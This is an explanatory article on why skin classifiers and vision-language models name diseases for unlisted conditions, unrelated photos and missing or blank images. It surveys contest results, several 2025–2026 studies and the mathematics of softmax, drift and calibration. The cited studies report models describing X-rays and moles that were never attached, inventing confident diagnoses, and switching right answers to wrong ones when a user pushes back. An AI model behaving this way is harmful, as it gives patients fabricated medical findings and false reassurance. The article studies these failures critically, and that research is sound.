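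The two cancers test classifiers in different ways. Amelanotic melanoma is an unusual form of a disease that most skin classifiers learn, and a classifier can have melanoma among its labels and still miss this form. In the ISIC contest, the top 25 algorithms recognised 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment.

Apps also make many errors on common diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (2026), ChatGPT and three skin apps gave the correct diagnosis for about 22% of images on average, and for only 14.6% of ordinary moles. So when an app misses a rare cancer, the lack of a label for it is only one possible reason.

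### A wrong answer with a probability of 100%

In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for emergency departments on 5,400 images with only three labels: hives, shingles and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). It correctly classified 96 of 100 images from another hospital. For 84 of the 100, it gave its chosen label a probability of 100%, rounded to the nearest whole percentage. One of those 84 was a case of shingles that it labelled as hives.

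A common safeguard is to withhold any result below a confidence threshold and leave the case to a doctor. At a threshold of 80%, the system would have withheld six results, including two of the four errors. At 99%, it would have withheld twelve, including three of the four. None of the thresholds that Lee and colleagues tried would have stopped the shingles error.

This case shows that a wrong label can have a probability too high for a threshold to catch, even when the image is of the right kind. But one error in 84 is a good record for probabilities that round to 100%, and shingles was on the list, so the case doesn't show how the classifier handles unlisted diseases. Lee and colleagues included no unlisted diseases in the test. They point out that contact dermatitis, a drug rash or deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot that can make a leg red and swollen) would still get one of the three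 labels, and they plan to add an "other" category with common look-alikes. The probabilities that such cases would receive are still unknown.

Lee and colleagues also looked at how medical staff use such labels. Nine doctors and nurses classified the 100 images unaided, then classified them again 15 days later with the classifier's label beside each one. They changed 93 answers, all from wrong to right, and 92 of the new answers matched the classifier's label. They also did not adopt the classifier's four wrong labels, but with one exception they had already classified those images correctly unaided. The test can't show what they would do with an unlisted disease, which they might not recognise and for which every available label would be wrong.

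### Longer lists and rare conditions

A longer list of labels leaves fewer diseases unlisted, but developers also need examples for each new label. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 419 labels on cases from Stanford's clinics. The 41,290 cases in its training data had only 204 main diagnoses, so more than half of the labels were never the main diagnosis in a training case.

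The team counted the model as correct if its top three diagnoses included the right one. It was correct for 82.6% of held-out cases from its usual sources, but for 73.6% of Stanford cases with photos taken by clinicians and 70.7% of those with photos taken by patients. Skin infections such as shingles were more common at Stanford than in the training data. When the team resampled the Stanford cases to match the training data's mix of conditions, the model's accuracy rose to 83.6% for clinicians' photos and 79.1% for patients' photos, while the accuracy of Stanford's dermatologists changed by less than two percentage points.

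Retraining the model with some of the Stanford cases, chosen to favour conditions scarce in the original data, raised its accuracy by more than ten points on both kinds of photo. Randomly chosen Stanford cases helped much less. This result is encouraging for rare diseases that developers know about and can find pictures of. It is weak evidence about other diseases, because Rikhye and colleagues dropped diagnoses that matched none of the 419 labels.

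### How dermatologists compare

The ISIC contest provides some evidence that doctors also do poorly on rare categories. Combalia and colleagues asked 18 dermatologists to classify test images in sets of 30, each designed to include five unlisted ones. The dermatologists recognised 26% of the unlisted images, while guessing would give 11%. The figure was 6% for all the algorithms and 1% for the top three.

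The best algorithm beat the dermatologists on the test as a whole, with about 19 correct answers per set compared with about 16. But it recognised almost none of the unlisted diseases, which can't be seen from the total scores alone.

A model that can't name Merkel cell carcinoma from a photo is failing at something many doctors would also fail at. *Burden of Disease, Early Diagnosis, and Treatment of Merkel Cell Carcinoma* notes that most physicians will rarely see a case and are likely to overlook it, and *Therapeutic Approaches for Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer* says it is easy to confuse with a cyst or a melanoma.

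But a doctor can respond correctly without first identifying the disease. The first of these reviews advises referring any patient with a firm, painless, fast-growing red or violet nodule to a dermatologist, and the diagnosis requires a biopsy. A doctor who suspects melanoma may well order that biopsy, which would reveal the mistake. A label from an app doesn't lead to a biopsy unless the app's designers build in a referral.

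The contest's dermatologists saw still images and could not examine the patient or order tests, so their 26% may understate what they would achieve in a clinic. Combalia and colleagues' article also does not report how often the dermatologists mistook an unlisted condition for cancer, so the algorithms' 47.1% cannot be compared with a human rate.

### From unlisted diseases to faces and cats

None of these studies included a face or a cat. Before the contest, a participant, apacheco, asked in the ISIC forum thread *None of the others category* whether the extra class might contain a car or a bird. An organiser replied that every image would show human skin.

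The contest's 1% is not the rate at which skin classifiers recognise unrelated photos. Eczema seen through a dermatoscope shares its colours, texture and framing with the diseases in the training data, while a photo of a cat does not. Guha Roy and colleagues describe non-skin images as comparatively easy to spot for this reason. An algorithm might therefore give every cat the ninth answer and still label eczema as cancer, so a developer who tests only with animals and faces learns little about the one case in five that Guha Roy and colleagues found outside the common conditions.

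The contest is also a poor guide to which label an unrelated photo would get. Pinkness may explain why classifiers labeled scars as basal cell carcinomas, and something similar might explain why Park and colleagues' classifier labeled all 102 faces "vascular lesion", but nobody has tested this.

The risk to the user is also different. Most users would see that a mole diagnosis for a photo of a cat is wrong, but someone with an unlisted disease may not notice a wrong diagnosis, because they have a real symptom and have taken the right kind of photo.

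## General AI models asked to diagnose from a blank or missing image

People also send photos of moles and rashes to general chatbots, which have no fixed list of diagnoses. These chatbots run on vision-language models, in which an image encoder converts the picture into numbers that a language model processes together with the words of the question. The language model then writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. It picks each piece from a closed list, as a skin classifier picks a label, but it can combine the pieces to write "I don't see an image" as well as "melanoma".

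A vision-language model can answer from the text alone if an upload fails or the user forgets to attach the image, whereas a mole classifier can't run without one. The sensible response is to ask for the missing image. Most researchers who have tested whether models do this either withheld the image or sent a blank one.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as which type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to leading models with no picture attached. The questions covered 20 categories, from skin lesions and brain scans to birds, licence plates and paintings. The team used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt. They called a response a mirage if it described a picture and did neither.

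The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the team added a common evaluation instruction telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

GPT-5 wrote an orderly radiology report on a chest X-ray that did not exist and found nothing wrong. Gemini 3 Pro described an acute stroke in the left half of a brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The false normal report could do as much harm as the false stroke diagnosis, because it gives the patient no reason to check whether the image uploaded.

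For a fixed-label classifier, confidence is the probability the model gives its answer, but Asadi and colleagues measured whether the wording contained any doubt. They tested the models through the API, the connection that other software uses. In the companies' own chat apps, the models pointed out the missing picture more often, perhaps because of added safeguards. But when the message stated that it had one attachment, the apps produced mirages about as often as the API did.

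### Melanoma without a mole

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times each for a final diagnosis from a missing image of a skin mole, chest X-ray, brain MRI, pathology slide and electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment were among the diseases it named most.

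Every request began with the false statement that one image was attached. This imitates software that has lost the image but kept the record of it, so the test is harder than one where the user forgets to attach an image.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) used nearly the same request with three later models and added a description of the patient. The models had to fill in a form whose diagnosis field they could leave empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always left it empty, and its highest rate of invented diagnoses was about 6%. That is a large improvement on Gemini 3 Pro, although the form may have helped, since it also had a field for whether an image was present. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient described, and did so about half the time for skin moles.

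Claude Opus 4.7 was given no picture of the mole it was asked to diagnose, and it declined every request that did not describe the patient. When the request began "I am a 65-year-old white man", it diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. When Vohra kept that opening but changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", it declined all 100 times. A refusal rate measured with one wording can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with another. Melanoma is more common in older white men, so the diagnoses may reflect population statistics that the model learned in training.

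In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, the explanation included a statement that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained "melanoma". Software that reads only the diagnosis field would miss even the limited warning available to a person reading the whole response.

### Why the question can be enough

Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from three sets of multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to GPT-5.1. They either said nothing about the missing pictures or told the model that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess. The model was less accurate in most categories when it was told. On a set covering 30 university subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. If these models were merely guessing, the warning should make little difference.

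Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that the warning makes the model more cautious, so that it relies only on obvious clues in the question. Without the warning, they propose, it answers as if a picture were there and draws on subtler patterns in how people write such questions. This suggests that part of the problem is that the model treats the picture as present by default. The evidence is indirect, because accuracy does not measure caution and the warning may have changed the answers in other ways.

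The questions can contain a lot of information about the answers. After training on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, a small language model that could not process images was tested on new questions from the same collection. It beat every image-reading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mathematically why training permits this. Training minimises a loss, the same average negative logarithm as for a fixed-label classifier. Let *L*<sub>image</sub> be the lowest loss that a model can reach by using the image, and *L*<sub>text</sub> the lowest it can reach by ignoring it. Then

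$$L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{image}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Here *H*(*A* | *Q*) is the entropy of the answer *A* for someone who knows only the question *Q*, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is the entropy for someone who also has the image *V*. The benefit of using the image therefore equals the information it adds to the question. Suppose that 95% of the training questions asking whether a polyp is present have the answer "yes". The entropy is then about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% comes within 0.29 bits of the best possible loss.

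The formula covers only questions that come with the right image. Ahmed and colleagues add that standard training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never rewards a model for declining to answer. The training of fixed-label classifiers has the same gap. It is less certain that the leading commercial models have it, because companies may well include such examples in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals would fit that explanation.

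Ahmed and colleagues tested the explanation by retraining one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The original model answered 44.7% of questions with blank or wrong images as if the image were valid. Further training on valid images alone raised this to 96.4%. Training that also included blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct answer, lowered it to 6.1%. Examples of refusal didn't help much by themselves. When the team used unanswerable questions about valid images instead, the rate was 77.3%. The model trained to refuse blank and wrong images also declined 22.2% of the valid images, up from 1.6%.

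### Exam questions with a blank picture

Two studies tested models on Italian medical exam questions with a blank image in place of the real one. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 multiple-choice questions that they judged impossible to answer properly without the picture. They gave each question to four models ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one.

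| Model | Correct with the real image | Correct with a blank image | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on blank images, largely because it refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when an image shows nothing to diagnose, so ranking models by accuracy would penalise the one that refused most often.

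A model that answers correctly without the image may have used the question's text rather than fabricated the answer. GPT-4o, for example, correctly identified seborrheic keratosis from a written description of a patient's lesion that included its size, colour and rough texture. The models' explanations show a clearer failure. Several models described specific ECG findings in a blank rectangle, and did so as confidently as they did for real images.

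A year later, the group tested whether a model that detects a blank image also declines to answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) used the same 60 questions and an unnamed model from the earlier study, with instructions that explicitly allowed it to abstain. The model identified the image as blank on 35 of the 60 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of those 35. It abstained on six questions in one run and four in another.

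The exam format probably explains some of this. In one response, the model listed the ECG features it could not assess, then picked an option because the format required one. Open questions from chatbot users don't have that requirement, so models could abstain more often in ordinary use. Even so, the result shows that a model can detect that an image is missing and still give a diagnosis.

The researchers also challenged each response, either by asking repeatedly whether the model was sure or by claiming that three specialists preferred another option. The few initial refusals all turned into answers. In the ECG case, the model reported an irregular heart rhythm in the blank image after a single "are you sure?" Two turns later it withdrew the finding, then chose a different option.

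Asking "are you sure?", as a user who doubts a diagnosis might, did not distinguish answers based on an image from answers given without one. Asking once changed 62.5% of the answers given with real images and 51.8% of those given with blank ones. Among questions the model had originally answered correctly both with and without the image, nearly all the changes that lasted to the end replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

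### A cat in place of a chest X-ray

Researchers usually test these models with a missing or blank image, but a person might instead send the wrong photo. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, come closest to the face-photo experiment on skin classifiers. They asked yes-or-no questions about findings such as pneumonia and either removed the X-ray or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Anyone can download the eight systems they tested, one of which was a fixed-label classifier.

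Gemma 4 26B, a general model from Google, declined to answer 1,599 of 1,852 questions about a cat photo, nearly always with the explanation that the image showed no chest. The fixed-label classifier could not decline, and it answered "yes" to 84% of the questions. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of model, but the effective sample is smaller than 1,852 because every question used the same photo and the questions covered little more than a dozen findings. The classifier has one output per finding, so the 84% consists of a few answers repeated many times.

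Not all the other general models behaved like Gemma. When Qwen3-VL-32B and the medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B answered questions about the cat picture, they always said "no". That answer is correct, but a patient who had uploaded the wrong file might take it to mean that their lungs were healthy. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that a "no" can't show whether a model recognised that the picture was not an X-ray or just found no sign of disease. Another medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" regardless of the picture.

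With no picture, Qwen3-VL-32B reported a finding in about 30% of its answers, compared with none for the cat picture. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered as if the image were valid for 73.9% of blank images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of images from another field. Tests with blank images may therefore overstate how often a model would diagnose an unrelated photo. They may also overstate how well a remedy works. When the team trained this model to decline only blank images, it declined all of them but still accepted about 92% of the wrong images.

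For commercial models, the broadest test is by Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*. They took questions from ten collections, half of them medical, and paired each with its own picture, a different picture from the same collection, a picture from another collection and a black rectangle. Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the unsuitable inputs without expressing doubt, Kimi K3 about 92% and GPT-5.4 about 97%. (The paper's own figures are lower because they are shares of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid.)

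These rates probably overstate how often the models gave false answers. An automated judge checked only for expressions of uncertainty, so a model that accurately described the wrong picture it was given also counted as failing. Ahmed and colleagues compared this kind of judge with one that was also given a caption of the picture. Across ten open models, the rates ranged from 70% to 98% with the first judge and from 45% to 88% with the second.

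The wording of the request made a large difference. When Miah and colleagues asked the models to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank before answering, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 15% of the unsuitable inputs, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. Weaker models benefited less, and Gemma 3 4B still accepted about 81%. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a similar effect for skin images. When researchers covered the lesion in 200 images, MedGemma 4B still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. When asked to describe the image first, it abstained in 72% of cases.

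### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models have been tested on medical images with the lesions erased, but not on unrelated photos. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used software to replace the lesions with matching tissue. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, then answered questions such as whether a polyp was present. They detected 83% to 89% of the real lesions, but also reported 41% to 62% of the erased ones as still present.

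Some of those reports may have been reasonable, because the software may have left signs of disease behind. Two trainee doctors who did not know which images Gurram had edited still found the abnormality in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Their readings give the strongest evidence that the erasure worked for colonoscopy images, where the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

Gurram also trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But on a separate set of X-rays, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Gurram attributes this to a shortage of pneumothorax examples in training, made worse by a later stage that pushed the model towards caution. A version retrained with more such cases found 53 of 100.

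These results suggest that naming a disease in the question can prompt even recent models to report it when it has been erased from the image. They don't show what the nine models would do with a portrait or a missing attachment, because an image with an erased polyp is still a colonoscopy image.

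## Why a classifier names a disease for almost any input

A fixed-label classifier returns a diagnosis for a face because the formula in its last step always gives one label the highest probability. That alone doesn't explain why the classifier picks one disease over another, or how high the probability will be. Two lines of research on the probability seem to contradict each other. One proves that confidence climbs towards 100% as an input grows more extreme, while the other finds that outputs settle towards a single, fairly cautious answer as inputs grow stranger. Both results hold under their own conditions, but neither fully explains what Park and colleagues found with faces, everyday sounds and movement data.

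### Softmax keeps only the differences

Suppose a skin classifier with seven labels gives one of them a logit of 4 and the other six a logit of 0. Softmax gives the first label a probability of

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 6e^{0}} = \frac{54.6}{60.6} \approx 90\%$$

If every logit is lowered by 8, so that the top label has −4 and the rest have −8, the top label still gets 90%, because the change multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. Every label now has a low score, but softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which haven't changed.

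A separate sigmoid for each label would turn a logit of −4 into 1.8% and a logit of −8 into 0.03%. A program could read such low scores for every label as "none of these". Developers can't simply apply this test to a trained softmax classifier. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't ensure that bad matches get low logits and good matches get high ones.

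The spread of the logits, however, strongly affects the top probability. Doubling the first set, to one 8 and six zeros, raises it from 90% to 99.8% without changing the ranking of the labels. Anything that spreads the logits further apart therefore raises the confidence, even if it has nothing to do with disease.

Researchers have long known that classifiers choose from a closed list of labels. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes deep networks as built to recognize a fixed set of classes. It reports that rejecting answers with a low softmax probability helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem of "fooling images", meaningless pictures that get confident labels.

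The forced choice explains why a classifier outputs a label at all, but not why some classifiers mostly output "yes" on inputs that show no disease. The Parkinson's classifier could have output "no" for all ten healthy people in MHEALTH, but it apparently output "yes" for nine. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier could also have output "no" for every label on a cat photo, but it mostly output "yes". Something in these inputs must have raised the logits, or at least failed to lower them.

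### Confidence far from the training data

One way for logits to get large is for the input itself to get large. Take an invented tremor classifier that looks at a single number, the amplitude *a* of a movement, and computes the logit

$$z = 4a - 2$$

Suppose a Parkinson's classifier was trained on data in which healthy resting hands had amplitudes of about 0.3 and trembling hands about 0.8. The sigmoid converts the corresponding logits into Parkinson's probabilities of 31% and 77%, which are reasonable and suitably uncertain. If a healthy person goes for a walk with the phone and produces an amplitude of 3, the logit is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, far higher than for a typical patient in the training data. The model had no examples of walking, so it extended the same linear relationship between amplitude and logit.

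Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of real networks behaves like this. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and many image networks use it between their layers. The theorem takes almost any input *x* and multiplies all its values by a number *α*. As *α* grows, the probability of some label *k* approaches certainty:

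$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Here *f_k* is the logit for label *k*, and the sum runs over all the labels.

The proof is short. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. So if you travel outwards from zero along the line *αx*, you can never return to a region that you have left. Since there are only finitely many regions, you eventually enter one and stay in it for good. From then on each logit has the form

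$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where *v_k* and *a_k* are fixed for that region. The label with the fastest growth takes the lead, its margin over every other label widens without limit, and softmax turns that margin into a probability near 100%.

Confidence does not always rise steadily as *α* increases. Suppose three labels have logits 0.5*α* + 1, 0.3*α* + 3 and −0.2*α*. At *α* = 1, the second label leads with 84%. At *α* = 10, the first two tie at 50% each, and at *α* = 50, the first has 99.97%. The second label leads at *α* = 1 because its constant is larger, but the constants have little effect by *α* = 50.

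The theorem requires that no two labels have the same *v* in a region, because their logits would then grow at the same rate. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition unless its output is constant. "Almost any" excludes the vanishingly rare inputs for which labels tie exactly for the fastest growth. The most important condition here is that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a face photograph or a spectrogram drawn as an image.

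Hein and colleagues tested how much the limit on pixel values protects image networks. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network assigned some label 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the team clipped those values back into range. In all four networks tested, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%. Valid images that produce unjustifiably high confidence are therefore easy to construct, although a phone camera is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

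A closed list of labels doesn't by itself make a classifier highly confident far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, an older design, each logit is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that far from all the examples, these functions fade, the logits approach zero and the probability is spread almost equally across the labels. With seven labels, each would get about 14%, though the network would still return one of them.

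### Whether the Parkinson's network receives amplitude

The invented tremor classifier is a tempting explanation for the wrong Parkinson's labels, since walking and cycling produce larger movements than a hand at rest. It only works if the size of a movement reaches the network. Sieberts and colleagues describe the winning method in the competition from which the Parkinson's classifier came. The team centred each recording, by subtracting its mean, and divided it by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. If a movement becomes *α* times larger, both the readings and the standard deviation *s* grow by *α*, which cancels:

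$$\frac{\alpha x - \alpha \bar{x}}{\alpha s} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

After this scaling step, a jog and a faint tremor have the same overall size. The invented classifier would be useless because it would receive nearly the same amplitude from everyone, and the theorem about growing inputs would not apply. The network would have to rely on the shape of the recording, such as its rhythm. A phone lying on a table records only sensor noise, which scaling would enlarge to the size of a jog. In a recording of 3,000 readings that is still except for one jolt, the jolt could become a spike of about 55 standard deviations.

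Park and colleagues' classifier probably had this scaling. They trained it as its makers specified and prepared the training and test data in the same way. But the method Sieberts and colleagues describe used the phone's rotation rate and eight pairs of layers, while Park and colleagues used acceleration and five layers. The original code, GuanLab's *PDDB*, includes a program that prepares raw accelerometer files for training, but its documentation doesn't describe any scaling.

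Park and colleagues' logit-based detection scores also suggest that runaway growth in the logits wasn't the cause. For a network with a single output, this score is just the logit. A recording from mPower scored higher than one from MHEALTH 41% of the time. If physical activity had pushed the logits far beyond their usual range, that figure would be close to zero. The classifier therefore seems to have given healthy, active people fairly ordinary "yes" scores. This inference assumes that the team computed the score directly from the single output, and it rests on only ten people in MHEALTH.

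### Drift towards one constant answer

There is evidence of the opposite behaviour for inputs that can't grow without limit. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, including everyday photographs, faces, product reviews and dermatoscope images. They then tested the networks on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees, such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. The outputs moved closer to one constant answer as the data differed more from the training data.

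This constant is the output that gives the lowest average loss on the training data if a network has to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, it is the mix of labels in the training set. For HAM10000, it would be about 67% ordinary mole, 11% melanoma and a little over 1% vascular lesions.

Kang and colleagues measured strangeness by training a simple second model to tell the training data from the test data. A score of 0.5 means the second model couldn't tell them apart, and a score of 1 means it always could. They also measured how far the network's outputs were from the constant answer, and repeated the training five times to see how much the results varied. The distance shrank as the strangeness score rose, across image and text networks and with three loss functions.

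The researchers also traced the cause inside the network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights and adds constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to the patterns that the training images produce. An image unlike those produces patterns that mostly don't match the weights, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. The team calculated what the last layers would output with no signal at all, and the result was close to the mix of labels in the training data.

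This makes it easier to see how the two results fit together. In both, the logits are a sum of a signal from the input and some constants. Hein and colleagues make the signal so large that the constants no longer matter, while in Kang and colleagues' experiments the signal fades and the constants are most of what remains. Ordinary unrelated pictures fall somewhere in between, as Hein and colleagues' measurements of average confidence show:

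| Network trained on | Its own test images | Random noise | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 49.2% (grey versions of CIFAR-10) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 80.0% (house numbers) |
| 100 everyday classes (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 57.0% (house numbers) |

Every network was less confident on unrelated pictures than on valid ones, which is consistent with a drift toward an even split. But the first three networks have ten labels each, so an even split would put confidence at 10%, and all three stayed far above that. A CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on pictures of house numbers, which is too high to be a useful sign of uncertainty. These networks classify everyday images, and a mole classifier's confidence on unrelated pictures could be higher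 or lower.

Kang and colleagues tested inputs whose correct label was still on the classifier's list, such as a sketch of a listed object, but not pictures for which every label is wrong. Their dermatoscope test used patients from a different country, and the network predicted a number rather than a diagnosis. They also found exceptions, such as images altered to mislead a digit classifier, which moved its outputs away from the constant answer.

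Park and colleagues' results don't look like a complete drift toward the most common training label. Their skin classifier labelled faces as vascular lesions and spread CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles over various lesion types, whereas a complete drift would have labelled them all ordinary moles. About 53% of the lung classifier's training data are normal breaths, so a complete drift would have labelled speech and laughter "normal". Park and colleagues mention crackles and wheezes, but they give no counts, so "normal" may have been common too.

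This argument can fail when developers give rare diseases extra weight in training, as they often do. The constant answer would then be spread almost evenly across the labels, and a faint leftover signal could make any of them the top result. Park and colleagues list several training settings for the skin classifier but don't mention whether they used this weighting.

Drift also explains why an ordinary classifier doesn't start to abstain when inputs become strange. Its constant answer is a mix of the listed diseases, and "I can't tell" isn't one of them. Kang and colleagues compared such a classifier with a network that predicts a reward for each possible action: 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for any one label is

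$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

so the constant answer favours abstaining. As the images became stranger, this network abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did.

The same reasoning may help explain why entrants in the 2019 ISIC contest so rarely used the ninth answer. A label without training examples has a share of zero in the constant answer. The winning team added some examples for it, but only about 1.4% as many as the contest had training images. Unless a team gives such a label extra weight, a classifier's output will rarely drift toward it.

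### Features the network learnt and features it lacks

The earlier layers of a classifier reduce the input to a list of numbers called features, which the last layer uses to compute the logits. A feature of a skin classifier might respond to a certain red, a sharp border or a network of brown lines. A sound classifier might have features for short bursts, and a motion classifier might have features for rhythms. Training strengthens the features that help separate the labels. Dermatoscope images contain no eyes or noses, so training on them would not create a face detector. A network first trained on everyday photographs may still have features that respond to faces, but its last layer has no label for faces.

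The familiarity hypothesis holds that when a network gives an unknown object low scores, the main reason is that familiar features are absent, not that the network has detected anything new. If that's right, the scores can mislead in both directions. A badly blurred mole loses familiar features and may score as low as a photo of a cat. A portrait of someone with a mole on the cheek keeps some of those features, so it may score high even though most of the picture is irrelevant to the task.

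The more an unknown input resembles the training data, the more familiar features it will activate. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories that a network confidently mistakes for similar ones from its training. *GHOST* (2025) showed that the ability to recognise unknown inputs can vary widely from one class to another. It models the typical features of each class separately and rescales the logits to reduce the influence of overall feature size. For a skin classifier, this variation between classes suggests that an average over all seven labels could hide one label that is assigned to many unrelated pictures.

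An unfamiliar input can also happen to activate a feature the network has learnt. One of Kang and colleagues' networks estimated age from face photographs. Its estimates drifted towards the constant answer, as expected, when the team blurred the photographs. But adding random bright and dark pixels strengthened the signal inside the network and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learnt to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They didn't confirm this, but the result is the nearest published parallel to a classifier labelling a face as a vascular lesion.

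Uneven skin is a real sign of age, but a network can also learn a shortcut, which is something that goes along with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted it to learn. Age was an obvious shortcut in the mPower data. According to Sieberts and colleagues, the people with Parkinson's in the competition's training data were 60.6 years old on average, and those without it were 34.7. A network could do well by recognising how older people move or hold a phone. The organisers scored the entries on a smaller group of people closer in age, but Park and colleagues don't mention any age matching for the 3,100 people in their data.

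There are other reasons to doubt that such networks learn to detect tremor. Sieberts and colleagues found that the top entries' predictions did not differ significantly between patients who had just taken their medication and patients who hadn't, even among those whose symptoms were known to fluctuate. A model that detected symptoms the drugs relieve should have shown some difference. The organisers also compared the features that networks had learnt with conventional measurements of movement and found no strong linear match. Even with the right kind of data, it isn't clear what the networks were responding to, so it is very hard to predict how they would respond to data from someone riding a bicycle.

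### Which mechanism could turn every face into a vascular lesion

The forced choice explains why every face gets a label, but not why that label is "vascular lesion". Unlimited growth doesn't apply, because pixel values have a maximum. Complete drift would explain why every face got the same label, but that label should have been "ordinary mole" unless the training balanced the classes.

Ordinary moles outnumber vascular lesions in HAM10000 by about 47 to 1, so in the constant answer the logit for moles is higher by the natural logarithm of 47, or about 3.9. If the network had no correction for rare classes, the features of a face must have raised the logit for vascular lesions by more than 3.9 relative to the logit for moles. Such a large shift would point to learnt features as the main cause.

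Colour is the most obvious possible explanation for why faces are labelled as vascular lesions, as it was for the pink scars in the ISIC contest. Vascular lesions tend to be red or purple, and faces have pink skin and red lips. Faces also have large smooth areas and lack the brown pigment patterns that mark most lesions in the dataset, and either of these could matter as much as redness. The published result is also consistent with a balanced training set and a weak remaining signal.

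The face photographs resemble one another far more than the CIFAR-10 pictures do, and similar inputs usually get similar outputs. The fact that all the faces got the same label is therefore less informative than it seems.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations, although the experiments would be simple. Researchers could turn the photographs grey, shift their colours towards green, blur the facial features or cover the face so that only the background remains, and see whether the label changes. Reporting all seven probabilities would help to distinguish a weak leftover signal from a strong one, and training the network several times would show whether the "vascular lesion" label recurs or is specific to one run.

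### Why calibration on valid data doesn't help

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct inflated confidence, doesn't change which disease a classifier names. It divides every logit by a positive number *T*, which developers choose so that the probabilities match the accuracy on valid data. With *T* = 2, logits of 8 and six zeros become 4 and six zeros, and the confidence drops from 99.8% to 90%. The order of the logits stays the same, so a face photo classified as a vascular lesion before calibration is still classified as one afterwards.

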